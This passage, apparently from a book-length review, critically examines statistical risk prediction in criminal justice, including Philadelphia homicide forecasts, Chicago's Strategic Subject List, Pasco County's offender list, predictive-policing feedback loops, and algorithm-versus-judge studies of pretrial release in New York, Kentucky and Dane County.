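Many instruments count recorded events such as arrests and missed court dates. When police patrol an area more heavily, they record more of these events there, including among people who will never be violent. Pollanen argues that this makes it harder to distinguish dangerous people from the rest, even if two groups have the same rate of violence.

In the paper's example, an instrument looks at ten possible risk markers and flags anyone who has enough of them. In both groups, 3% of people will be violent, and those people have the same chance of having each marker. Among everyone else, each marker appears in 15% of the less-policed group and 35% of the more-policed one. The same rule gives very different results:

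| | Less-policed group | More-policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of future violent people flagged | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 57 | 4.2 |
| PPV | 64% | 11% |

The false positive rate rises much faster than the number of markers because the rule flags only people with many of them. A modest increase in each marker moves many people just below the cut-off above it. Pollanen calls the result a "Surveillance Ceiling" because the best ratio achievable at any cut-off in the more-policed group is no higher than the best in the less-policed group.

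The direction of this effect is plausible, but the example greatly exaggerates its likely size. Its ratio of 57 is about ten times the top of Pollanen's own range for real tools. The example also assumes that heavier policing adds markers only to people who will not be violent. If it also adds markers to people who will be violent, the instrument correctly flags more of them, which partly offsets the false alarms. When Pollanen tests a small increase of this kind, the gap in PPV narrows from about sixfold to about fivefold.

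In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. These figures fit the theory, but they would also fit a real difference in past offending. Pollanen presents them as an illustration and does not claim that policing caused the gap. To test the theory, researchers would need a measure of violence that does not depend on how heavily police patrol an area.

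### Forecasting murder in Philadelphia

The best case for predicting such rare crimes comes from Philadelphia's probation and parole department, which aimed to offer people more help and supervision. In 2006, the department was supervising more than 22% of the people arrested for murder in the city and 16% of the murder victims. Its officers typically had 150 to 200 clients each and saw most of them once a month. The department wanted to identify the most dangerous clients and assign them to officers with fewer than 20 clients, who could see them often and arrange therapy, health care or job training.

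Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, analyzed more than 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004. They predicted whether prosecutors would charge the person with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. They trained a random forest on 30,000 cases, using attributes such as age, previous gun convictions and race, and tested it on the rest:

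| | Charged | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

The forest flagged 43% of the people who were later charged. Its likelihood ratio was 6.4, slightly above the top of Pollanen's range, even though the outcome was rarer than those Pollanen considers. But because the base rate was 1%, only 6.3% of flagged people were later charged (the PPV), or about 15 false alarms for each correct flag. Berk and colleagues report a rate of a little under eight in 100 among flagged people, which they describe as an eightfold improvement on the base rate, but the improvement on the test data was about sixfold.

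Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, since fewer than half of murders in Philadelphia appeared to lead to an arrest and the data probably missed some killers. The department also expected many flagged people to commit other serious crimes. A flag that is right about homicide 6% of the time may be right about serious crime in general much more often, but Berk and colleagues do not report that rate.

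Berk and colleagues also present the forest as far better than logistic regression, which flagged only two of the 30,000 people in the training data and missed 321 of the 322 who faced a charge. The comparison is unfair because the regression flagged people only if their predicted risk exceeded 50%, which almost nobody's did, whereas they had adjusted the forest to flag many more people. Lowering the regression's cut-off would have been a fairer test. The two methods might still have differed, because the risk of homicide fell steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then levelled off, a pattern that a simple regression would miss. But in the ministry's study, regression did almost as well as the newer methods.

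### How much worse is a missed killing than a false alarm?

Department officials told Berk and colleagues that failing to identify a future killer was about ten times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm would mainly mean that the department provided some extra services, which might be worth providing anyway. The researchers adjusted the mix of people with and without homicide charges in the sample used to grow each tree until the forest made roughly ten false alarms for each case it missed.

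That is not the same as making a missed case ten times as costly. Suppose that a missed case costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, and that acting on a flag always prevents the crime. Flagging a person whose risk is *p* is worthwhile if *cp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that

*p* > 1/(1 + *c*)

If *c* is 10, the cut-off is 9.1%, but the people the forest flagged had an average risk of only 6.3%. On the test data, the forest made 147 correct flags and 2,193 false alarms. By the department's own weighting, the correct flags made up for only 1,470 false alarms, so flagging nobody would have been better. The correct flags would offset all the false alarms only if a missed case counted about 15 times as much as a false alarm.

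A ratio of 15 is easy to defend when one error leads to a killing and the other to more time with a probation officer, but the calculation assumes that the extra help always works. If it prevented one in five of the crimes, the break-even ratio would be about 75. Berk and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew whether the services would prevent homicides, and they called for a randomized trial. From 2009 to 2017, Philadelphia used a random forest to forecast serious reoffending, according to Setchi and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the forecasts saved lives.

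The same formula explains why Pollanen requires flags to be right much more often. A 50% cut-off implies that detaining a harmless person is as bad as failing to prevent a violent crime, and a 75% cut-off implies that it is three times as bad. Pollanen uses 50% only as a familiar benchmark, but cites an analysis by the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson, which concluded that the risk needed to justify detention is substantially higher. Pollanen also says that the results do not rule out prediction for decisions that leave people free. A PPV of 6% can therefore be high enough to justify a smaller caseload, even though it is far too low to justify detention.

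Berk and colleagues defend their forecasts by comparing them with the judgments staff already make about how dangerous people are. Usually nobody checks the accuracy of those judgments, and refusing to use a model does not remove their errors or biases. With a model, the public can at least see the errors and argue about them. For example, removing information about race would have raised the forecasting error by only two percentage points, and Berk and colleagues say the city could reasonably accept that increase to make the system more legitimate.

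The harm a false alarm does depends on what an agency uses the forecast for. Philadelphia judges asked for the homicide forecasts to help them make bail decisions. If they had jailed everyone the model flagged, about 15 people without a later homicide charge would have been in jail for each person with one. The department's ten-to-one weighting, chosen for a programme of extra services, would no longer have made sense.

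## Chicago's police list and the prediction of shootings

From 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police used a series of models, most of which were called the Strategic Subject List, to estimate who would be involved in a shooting as a victim or an offender. Unlike Philadelphia's probation department, which wanted its homicide forecasts to bring people more help, the police never settled what officers should do about the people on the list. Researchers later used the department's records to predict only who would become a victim, and community organisations used a closely related model to choose which men to offer jobs and therapy.

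### What the list scored

A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models with $3.8 million in federal grants. The first version predicted who would become a homicide victim, using only two inputs. These were how many of the people arrested with someone had later died by homicide, and how many such victims were one step further away through shared arrests. The predicted risk rose faster with each extra link to a victim. For a few people it was thousands of times higher than the general public's, which was probably an artefact of the curve, so the developers capped it at 500 times.

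In March 2013, police headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 people. Each district was supposed to get the 20 residents with the highest scores, plus anyone whose score was at the cap, but headquarters staff changed some of the names based on their own police intelligence.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the list had grown to 399,412 people by July 2018, because the department was scoring everyone it had arrested in the previous four years. The fifth version of the model predicted involvement in a shooting within 18 months. It used age at the latest arrest, past injuries from shootings and assaults, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling. A sixth version, with a new name, dropped drug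 arrests and gang affiliation.

Only people the police department had arrested could have a score, because it gave identification numbers to no one else. This included people arrested once for a minor traffic offence but excluded gunshot victims with no arrests. The score also didn't separate likely victims from likely shooters, who presumably need different things from the police.

### What officers did with it

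Commanders received almost no instructions on how to use the list. For *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation for the RAND Corporation, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. In most districts, officers simply made more contact with people on the list, visiting them at home or stopping to talk when they noticed them on the street. In one district, police and a non-profit that could arrange services delivered letters warning people of their risk.

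Later uses were more punitive. Police used the list to help select people for a programme of "custom notifications", which was meant to connect them with social services but could expose them to harsher charges at their next arrest. District commanders could also use the score to choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors could read them.

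Many officers misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but in the department's data, 16% were confirmed gang members.

### The RAND evaluation

The department refused to let researchers randomize who went on the list. But headquarters had left off some people with high scores, which gave Saunders and colleagues a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave each a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics would be on the list. This gave more weight to people who closely resembled the 426 people on the list. After weighting, the comparison group carried about as much information as 273 people. Its average risk score was still lower than the listed group's (209 compared with 269), so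 the researchers also adjusted for the score in a regression.

Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. Three of the 426 people on the list were among the city's 405 homicide victims, so even protecting everyone on the list would have prevented fewer than 1% of the killings.

Chicago's homicides fell by about four a month when the list appeared. To check whether the list was responsible, the researchers repeated the analysis as if it had started earlier, trying each month from October 2012. They found drops at least as large for those earlier dates, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

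The one clear difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police told the researchers that they searched the list for suspects after a shooting, which would explain the result without any change in how often people on the list shot someone. The study can't show whether searching the list helped police catch more of the right people or led them to overlook suspects who weren't on it.

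I would not put much weight on the 2.88, because it rests on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The evaluation also tested five outcomes, and a simple correction for that raises the *p*-value from about 0.014 to 0.07. The evidence that the list failed to protect people is limited too, because so few of them died that only a very large effect on homicide would have been detectable. In *Individuals*, part of a running catalogue of policing evaluations, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the study as rigorous and its result as "no evidence of effect".

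RAND tested only the first version of the list, and the department had moved on to the fifth by the time RAND published its results. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version had some involvement in gun violence within 18 months. Nobody evaluated versions two to five independently.

### Old scores and the end of the programme

The inspector general found that the department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Officers could therefore still see an 18-month forecast almost a year after the period it covered had ended. People kept their old scores even if they had stayed out of trouble or their risk had risen. Their scores also did not fall as they aged, although younger people got higher scores.

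The models also counted arrests that ended in an acquittal or without charges. The Chicago Office of Inspector General warned that the programme may have effectively punished people for crimes they had not been convicted of. It recommended that any future model treat arrests and convictions differently.

The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. It had no plan for running the model without the university, and in August it still did not have a copy of the algorithm.

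### Predicting who will be shot

The list's failure does not show that shootings are unpredictable. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used 20 years of Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot, fatally or not, in the next 18 months.

They chose to predict who would be shot because arrests are a poor record of who fires a gun. In the early 2010s, fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest. But most people with a gunshot wound get medical care, and Illinois requires hospitals to report such wounds to the police. Records of shooting victims are therefore fairly consistent across racial groups, even though the arrest histories used to predict victimization may not be.

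The model used a form of gradient boosting with 1,411 inputs, including a person's own arrests and injuries and those of people connected to them through earlier incidents. It scored anyone who had been arrested at least once, or reported as a victim at least twice, in the previous 50 months. Heller and colleagues trained it on earlier periods and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018, which is a harder test than the random split in the Georgia contest.

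| | 500 highest scores | 4,244 highest scores | Everyone with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting victims | 83 | 486 | 2,827 |
| Share who became victims | 16.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| Share of all victims in the city | 2% | 11.5% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio | 23 | 15 | 1 |

The likelihood ratios, calculated from the published counts, are far above the range of two to six that Pollanen estimated for pretrial tools. This is partly because it is easier to pick out people at extreme risk from everyone with recent police contact than from defendants who already resemble each other. The strict cut-off also raises the ratios, but it misses most victims. Even with ratios this high, five of every six people in the top 500 were not shot.

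That is still accurate enough to justify spending a lot on help. Heller and colleagues put the social cost of a gunshot injury at about $2.3 million, so the 83 injuries cost about $191 million. A programme that halved the risk would pay for itself if it cost no more than $190,900 per person.

#### Performance across groups

The predicted risks matched the actual rates for Black, white and Hispanic people, except that they were somewhat too high for the Hispanic people with the highest scores. Black people's average predicted risk was 2.2 times that of the others, and it did not overstate how often they became victims.

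Data shaped by uneven policing can still give accurate group averages when a model is trained on actual gunshot injuries. Suppose that police arrest young men in one neighbourhood for conduct they ignore in another. An arrest in the first neighbourhood is weaker evidence of danger, and the model can learn to give it less weight. A model trained to predict arrests would not make this correction, because the same policing would affect the outcome being predicted. Even with correct averages, a model will rank some people in the wrong order if police target some streets in a neighbourhood more than others and the data do not record which streets.

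The model also couldn't score a third of the city's shooting victims, because they had too little recent police contact. It scored 78% of Black male victims, but half or fewer of the victims in other groups. A service that took only the 4,244 people with the highest scores would reach mostly young Black men and almost no women, so it would probably miss many victims of domestic shootings.

Simpler models performed almost as well. The 4,244 people ranked highest by gradient boosting included 486 of the victims, compared with 443 for an ordinary linear regression with the same inputs and 419 for one with only ten inputs. Removing race made almost no difference. Removing a person's own arrests cut the number to 432, so arrest records are informative despite their faults. Because the model relies on these records, it would need regular retraining in a city where arrests have fallen as much as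 they have in Chicago.

Heller and colleagues argue against giving such predictions to police. The model estimates who will be shot, and nobody has shown that the same people are the most likely to shoot someone, so police would be restraining people because of their risk of becoming victims.

### READI Chicago

Prediction can save lives only if there is a programme that works for the people it identifies. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) tested the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI Chicago) in a randomized trial of 2,456 men. The programme offered 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice their own thinking and slow down in a conflict. Men in the control group could look for other services.

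A model closely related to the one used by Heller and colleagues picked some of the men for READI, outreach workers in the neighbourhoods recommended others, and the rest were leaving prison or jail. The organisations running READI did not tell the police who was on the algorithm's list.

The men were at very high risk, with 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men in the control group over 20 months. Fifty-five percent of those offered a place started the programme, about the same share as in programmes for people in much less danger.

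Before the trial, the researchers chose as their main outcome an index with three equally weighted parts: becoming the victim of a shooting or homicide, arrest for a shooting or homicide, and arrest for other serious violence. READI had no statistically significant effect on this index. In the prepublication working paper by Bhatt and colleagues, participants had 18% fewer shooting and homicide victimizations and 13% more arrests for other serious violence, but both estimates were too imprecise to establish whether READI increased or decreased these outcomes.

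Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but this result is suggestive at best, because Bhatt and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.13 after correcting for the number of tests. The working paper put the reduction at 2.1 arrests per 100 participants. If half of the men got an offer, that is about 14 fewer arrests across the trial. Most shootings in Chicago never lead to an arrest, so even a real fall in shootings would be hard to detect in these data.

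Whether READI was worth its cost depends on how one treats that result. Shootings are so costly that the estimated savings were $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, or four to 18 times the programme's cost. A city deciding whether to fund it could reasonably give this estimate more weight than an index that counts a robbery arrest as heavily as a killing. But the researchers had chosen the index in advance so that they could not pick the most favourable outcome afterwards.

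The results were much stronger for men whom outreach workers had recommended, a subgroup the researchers had also specified in advance. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimizations by 43%, and both results held up after correction. The men the algorithm selected had a higher predicted risk on average but benefited less.

Part of the explanation is that outreach workers passed over men who they thought weren't ready to change. At every level of predicted risk, the men they recommended were later involved in more gun violence than the men the algorithm chose, which indicates that the workers also knew things police records do not contain. But the benefit was concentrated among recommended men who also had a high predicted risk. This suggests using the model to narrow down the candidates and having outreach workers choose among them, although that comparison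 was exploratory and would need to be tested in a new trial.

The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2025), which worked on the READI evaluation, cites earlier randomized studies in which other community programmes based on behavioural science significantly reduced violence. None of this evidence isolates the value of the algorithm, because every man in the trial had been judged high-risk by one method or another.

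### Pasco County's list

Chris Nocco, the sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, took the opposite approach. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), describes how his office used a points formula to find "prolific offenders". People got points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Their scores also rose if they missed a court date or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of names, from which analysts chose about 100.

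Deputies then visited them repeatedly, making more than 12,500 checks in five years. The programme covered almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18. Rio Wojtecki, who was 15, had one set of charges, for stealing motorized bicycles from carports. He already had a probation officer, but deputies visited his home at least 21 times in about four months.

When families did not cooperate, deputies looked for minor violations. They fined one mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens. A former corporal said his team had measured people's grass. He also said that when two teenagers refused to come out of a house, "we arrested the dad". The father, Robert Jones, later moved his family out of the county. A few parents told the reporters that they welcomed the visits or did not mind them.

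The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries, thefts and car thefts. But property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. This comparison is rough, but it is better evidence than the county's own trend. The reporters found no sign that the list disproportionately targeted people by race.

The office also flagged children as "at-risk" using their grades, school discipline and adverse childhood experiences, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which later won a court case over records of the programme.

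Jones and three other residents sued in March 2021, arguing that the visits violated their rights to family association, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco* records that the judge dismissed their equal protection claim because people on the list were not a protected class. In 2022 the office still said it would not apologize for the programme, but the next year it told the court that it was phasing out the list (Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024)).

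The case ended just before trial in December 2024. The sheriff agreed to pay $105,000 through an insurance fund and never to resume a similar programme of repeated visits without suspicion (Institute for Justice, *Settlement Agreement and Release*, 2024). The agreement states that the checks went beyond what any member of the public may do when knocking on a door, and that they interfered with family life and liberty. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced that the sheriff had admitted violating the constitution (Wilson, *Case Closed*, 2024), which is somewhat overstated because he also denied liability. The court had found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but because of the settlement it never ruled on how deputies had applied them. The case therefore shows other sheriffs that such a programme can be expensive, but it sets no binding precedent.

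### When acting on a score changes the data

Under Pasco's formula, a high score can lead to police visits that push the score higher. Deputies visit someone because of a high score and write a ticket for a missing house number. If the person misses the court date, the score goes up, and the next visit seems better justified.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn much like Dawid's. Each ball's colour stands for one of two districts. The police draw a ball, patrol that district, and add another ball of the same colour if they find a crime. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 12% of the time in the first district and 10% of the time in the second. A sensible department might send about 55% of its patrols to the first. In the model, the first district's share instead rises slowly towards 100%, because police find crimes only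 where they patrol and each find makes them more likely to return. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a value that depends on chance in the early draws.

The drift can be extremely slow when the rates are close. It can be corrected by weighting each crime found by the inverse of the district's share of patrols, so a crime found in a district with a quarter of the patrols counts four times. The urn then settles at 55%. Crimes that victims report also weaken the loop, since police learn of them without being there.

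Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for the same effect in real records by running a published place-based policing algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. They compared its targets with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police mainly to a few areas where they had already made many drug arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The study simulated the policing of a crime that victims rarely report, so it is close to the worst case.

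A feedback loop can also form around one person. For example, two men might each commit ten offences a year. If police detect 5% of the first man's offences, and 15% of the second's because he is on a list, the chance of at least one arrest in a year is 40% for the first man (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 80% for the second (1 − 0.85¹⁰). An analyst checking the list against arrests would conclude that the second man posed twice the risk, and a model retrained on these arrests would also rate him at twice the risk.

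Something like the first step of this loop happened in Chicago. Saunders and colleagues found that people on the list were about 50% more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form on which officers record a stop or conversation. They were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall, so the loop may have been weak. The fifth version of the list counted drug arrests, which depend heavily on where police look, so it was more exposed to the loop than the sixth.

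There is better evidence that a first arrest raises a young person's later record. Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014), in *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*, used the same study of Chicago children as Montana and colleagues, and matched a few dozen young people who had a first arrest with similar ones who had none. The first arrest was followed by an increase in self-reported offending and a considerably larger increase in later arrests, which was mostly separate from the increase in offending. An instrument that counts arrests would record both increases as higher risk. The sample was small, and matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the groups.

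### How far arrests and offences diverge

If police are more likely to arrest one group for the same conduct, its members will have longer records and higher scores. To measure this effect, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how many offences go unrecorded in each demographic group and added these to real arrest records. Four instruments in current use gave Black people scores 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than those of white people with similar arrest records. When the researchers matched people on their estimated offences instead, the gap was 4.5 to 11 points.

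The second comparison is closer to what most people mean by fairness, since it compares the scores of people who did the same things. It is also much less certain, because it depends on estimates of unrecorded crimes. Most audits compare people with equal arrest records, which hides any unfairness in how they got those records.

The direction of the bias may differ between crimes. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, 2021) studied violent offences reported to police in 16 US states and found that police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black ones. A score for violence and a score for any arrest could therefore err in opposite directions. Heavier policing may also make a flag less precise, as in Pollanen's theorem, even where it does not change the average score.

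### Border Patrol's predictive units

Chicago and Pasco have given up their lists, but US federal agents are using prediction to choose whom to stop. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers across the country for travel patterns it considered suspicious, and that this had led to stops, searches and some arrests.

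In 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units were also analyzing financial activity. The units pass their findings to local police, who pull over people the government considers worth searching, even though nobody suspects them of any particular crime.

Unlike the Chicago list, these units aim to catch people in the act, so a search immediately shows whether they were right. That makes their accuracy easier to check than that of a forecast about the next 18 months. The agency could publish how many flagged drivers its partners stopped and how many of the searches found anything illegal. But if police search only flagged cars, every discovery will seem to support the method, and no one will know how often searches of other cars would have found something illegal.

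## Pretrial release in New York and Kentucky: judges compared with algorithms

A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial has to predict what that person will do, with or without a risk assessment instrument, and often in a hearing that lasts only a few minutes. An instrument with a modest AUC and many false alarms may still be an improvement if the judge would make more mistakes without it. This is the strongest argument for prediction in criminal justice. Pretrial release is a good place to test it because outcomes are known within months and courts record decisions about very large numbers of people.

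Much of this research is about predicting failure to appear in court. People miss hearings for many reasons, including forgetting the date, so an instrument that predicts missed hearings well may be worse at predicting crime.

### Simulated bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec, Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2018) used records of arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. About 758,000 of these arrests required a decision on pretrial release. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a gradient-boosting model to predict this. They trained it on released defendants, using age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, and then tested it on other cases.

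Judges released about 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released missed a hearing. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed a hearing.

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated two policies that replace the judges' choices with the model's ranking. The first detains as many people as the judges did, but always the riskiest, and cuts missed hearings by 24.7%. The second detains only enough people to keep missed hearings at the judges' level, and cuts detention by 41.9%. Applied to 1,000 defendants, those percentages give roughly these numbers:

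| | Judges | Model, same detention | Model, same missed hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 264 | 264 | 153 |
| Released | 736 | 736 | 847 |
| Released and missed a hearing | 112 | 84 | 112 |

New arrests also fell in the simulations, including arrests for violence, and the researchers could get these gains while reducing racial disparities in detention. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), three of the researchers and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein estimated that the second policy would keep about 20,000 people a year out of jail, in a city where around 50,000 were jailed. Black and Hispanic people would benefit most because they accounted for nearly 90% of jail stays.

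The judges tended to treat too many people charged with felonies as high-risk and too few people charged with misdemeanours, and gave too little weight to previous offences. Inconsistency seems to have added to their errors. *Man and machine* describes a second model, trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of defendants' behaviour, that reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model copies the judges' general policy, including its biases, but leaves out the variation between judges and from day to day.

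### No outcomes for detained people

Both simulations depend on defendants whom a judge detained but the model would release. The records don't show what these defendants would have done if released, because they were in jail and could not skip a hearing.

The gap can also distort training. Suppose that 40% of defendants with two recent missed hearings would miss another if released, but judges release only those with a relative in the courtroom, and 20% of these miss court. A model trained on their court records, without data on who had a relative present, will predict a 20% risk for everyone with two missed hearings. If a court then releases all of them based on that prediction, twice as many as predicted will miss court.

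Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe how detained people would have behaved if released, so they assumed that these people would have behaved like released people with similar records. This assumption is too optimistic if judges notice signs of risk that the records leave out. They checked it using differences between lenient and strict judges.

For example, suppose a group of lenient judges and a group of strict ones each handle 1,000 comparable cases. The lenient judges release 900 people, of whom 150 miss a hearing. The strict judges release 800, of whom 125 do. The strict judges' 100 extra detentions therefore prevent 25 missed hearings. The researcher then simulates detaining the 100 people with the highest predicted risk among the 900 whom the lenient judges released. All 900 have a recorded outcome, so the researcher knows how many of those 100 missed a hearing. If 45 did, detaining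 them would have prevented 45 missed hearings with the same number of extra detentions. In the New York data, selecting the extra detentions by predicted risk did give better results than the stricter judges' selections.

This comparison requires the two groups of judges to receive similar cases. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) found in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that case assignment was as good as random among judges who worked in the same courtroom on the same shift and weekday in the same month.

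The method can also show only what happens when a model detains more people than lenient judges do, not when it releases people whom even those judges detained. The results are therefore good evidence that judges released many people who were riskier than the ones they detained, but weaker evidence that the city could have safely cut detention by 42%.

Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a model treats racial groups equally. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) define algorithmic discrimination as different treatment of Black and white defendants who have the same potential for misconduct, which can't be observed in people who are jailed. They estimated this discrimination using the near-random assignment of judges in New York. A very lenient judge releases almost everyone, so that judge's caseload shows how almost all defendants would behave if released. Discrimination arises when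 the model's inputs, such as arrest records, differ between Black and white people with the same potential. Removing these differences from the inputs eliminated the discrimination in their estimates. Their algorithms also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

### Mistakes or different aims

A judge who detains a lower-risk defendant and releases a higher-risk one may have misjudged the risks, or may have weighed something other than risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges see a risk score. Judges often gave young people shorter sentences despite their high risk, following a long tradition of blaming young people less. A simulation that counts only reoffending would treat this leniency as an error.

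To test judges' decisions, Rambachan and Ludwig divided defendants into groups by characteristics that might affect a judge's aims, such as race and age, then split each group into ten bands of predicted risk. The test allows a judge to be as strict or lenient as she likes towards each group, and to know things about defendants that the data omit. She fails if, within a group, the people she releases in one band are more likely to miss court than those she detains in another.

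The risk of the people a judge detained is hard to estimate, but lenient judges' records can put an upper limit on it. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 people in a low-risk band, and 10 of those released miss court. Even if all 10 detained people would also have missed court, the total cannot exceed 20. The judge being tested releases 70 of 100 comparable people, and seven of them miss court. At most 13 of the 30 people she detained would therefore have missed court, or 43%. If half of the people she released from a high-risk band missed court, the low-risk people she detained were safer on average than the high-risk people she released. Private information about them could not explain this, because the 43% limit holds whatever she knew.

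At least five (20%) of the 25 judges who heard the most cases failed the test. These judges reacted too little to differences in risk. Replacing their decisions with a statistical rule would have produced results at least as good under a range of views about how bad detention is compared with a missed hearing.

This finding is more modest than the simulated 42% cut in detention, but it rests on weaker assumptions. The test is lenient by design, so the judges who passed it were not necessarily accurate. A judge who failed may not have made a mistake, because the judge's aims could depend on something the groups don't account for, such as a defendant's family. Rambachan and Ludwig got similar results when they changed which characteristics could affect a judge's aims. They warn that the results may not describe New York judges now, because the state changed its bail law in 2019.

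### Kentucky makes risk scores compulsory

Simulations assume that judges follow the model's recommendations, but judges in Kentucky remained free to decide. A June 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail. It also made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and judges had to give a reason for departing from that default.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after the change. Judges began to set money bail much less often, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly. Released defendants missed more hearings and committed more new crimes. Over the next few years, judges gradually returned to their old habits and the changes faded.

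A court that releases more people can expect some increase in missed hearings, however it chooses them. The New York simulations suggested that better choices could avoid this increase, but Kentucky's judges did not avoid it. The comparison is imperfect because Kentucky used a simple checklist, not a machine-learning model, and the law changed the default decision as well as the information judges received. Stevenson also compared time periods instead of randomizing cases, though the size of the dataset makes the broad pattern credible.

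Judges overrode the default most of the time. If they had followed the recommendations, 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail, but only about 29% were. Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in rural areas, where most defendants are white, changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. After allowing for different regional trends, Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

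Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude from evidence in Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of risk assessment tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". In Virginia, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

An override can also improve a decision when the judge has information that the instrument doesn't use. Researchers can't tell these overrides from mistakes by the override rate alone. They need to compare how defendants behave under judges who override often and under judges who rarely do.

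### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

Kentucky replaced its checklist in 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free tool that many American courts now use. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development, which drew on 750,000 cases from more than 300 jurisdictions. The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, another for new criminal activity, and a warning flag for new violence. It does not consider race, sex, employment, education or drug use.

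The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, in one of the few randomized trials of a risk instrument in court. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, in a randomly chosen half of the hearings, the court official who set bail, called a commissioner, saw the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them, as did the lawyers on both sides. In the other half, none of them did. The commissioner could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying.

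Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the scores changed decisions modestly, in the direction of the recommendations. These are the decisions for people who scored 5 for new criminal activity, which indicates high risk:

| | PSA shown | PSA not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
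| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

Defendants committed a recorded new offence in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant effect on violence, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities.

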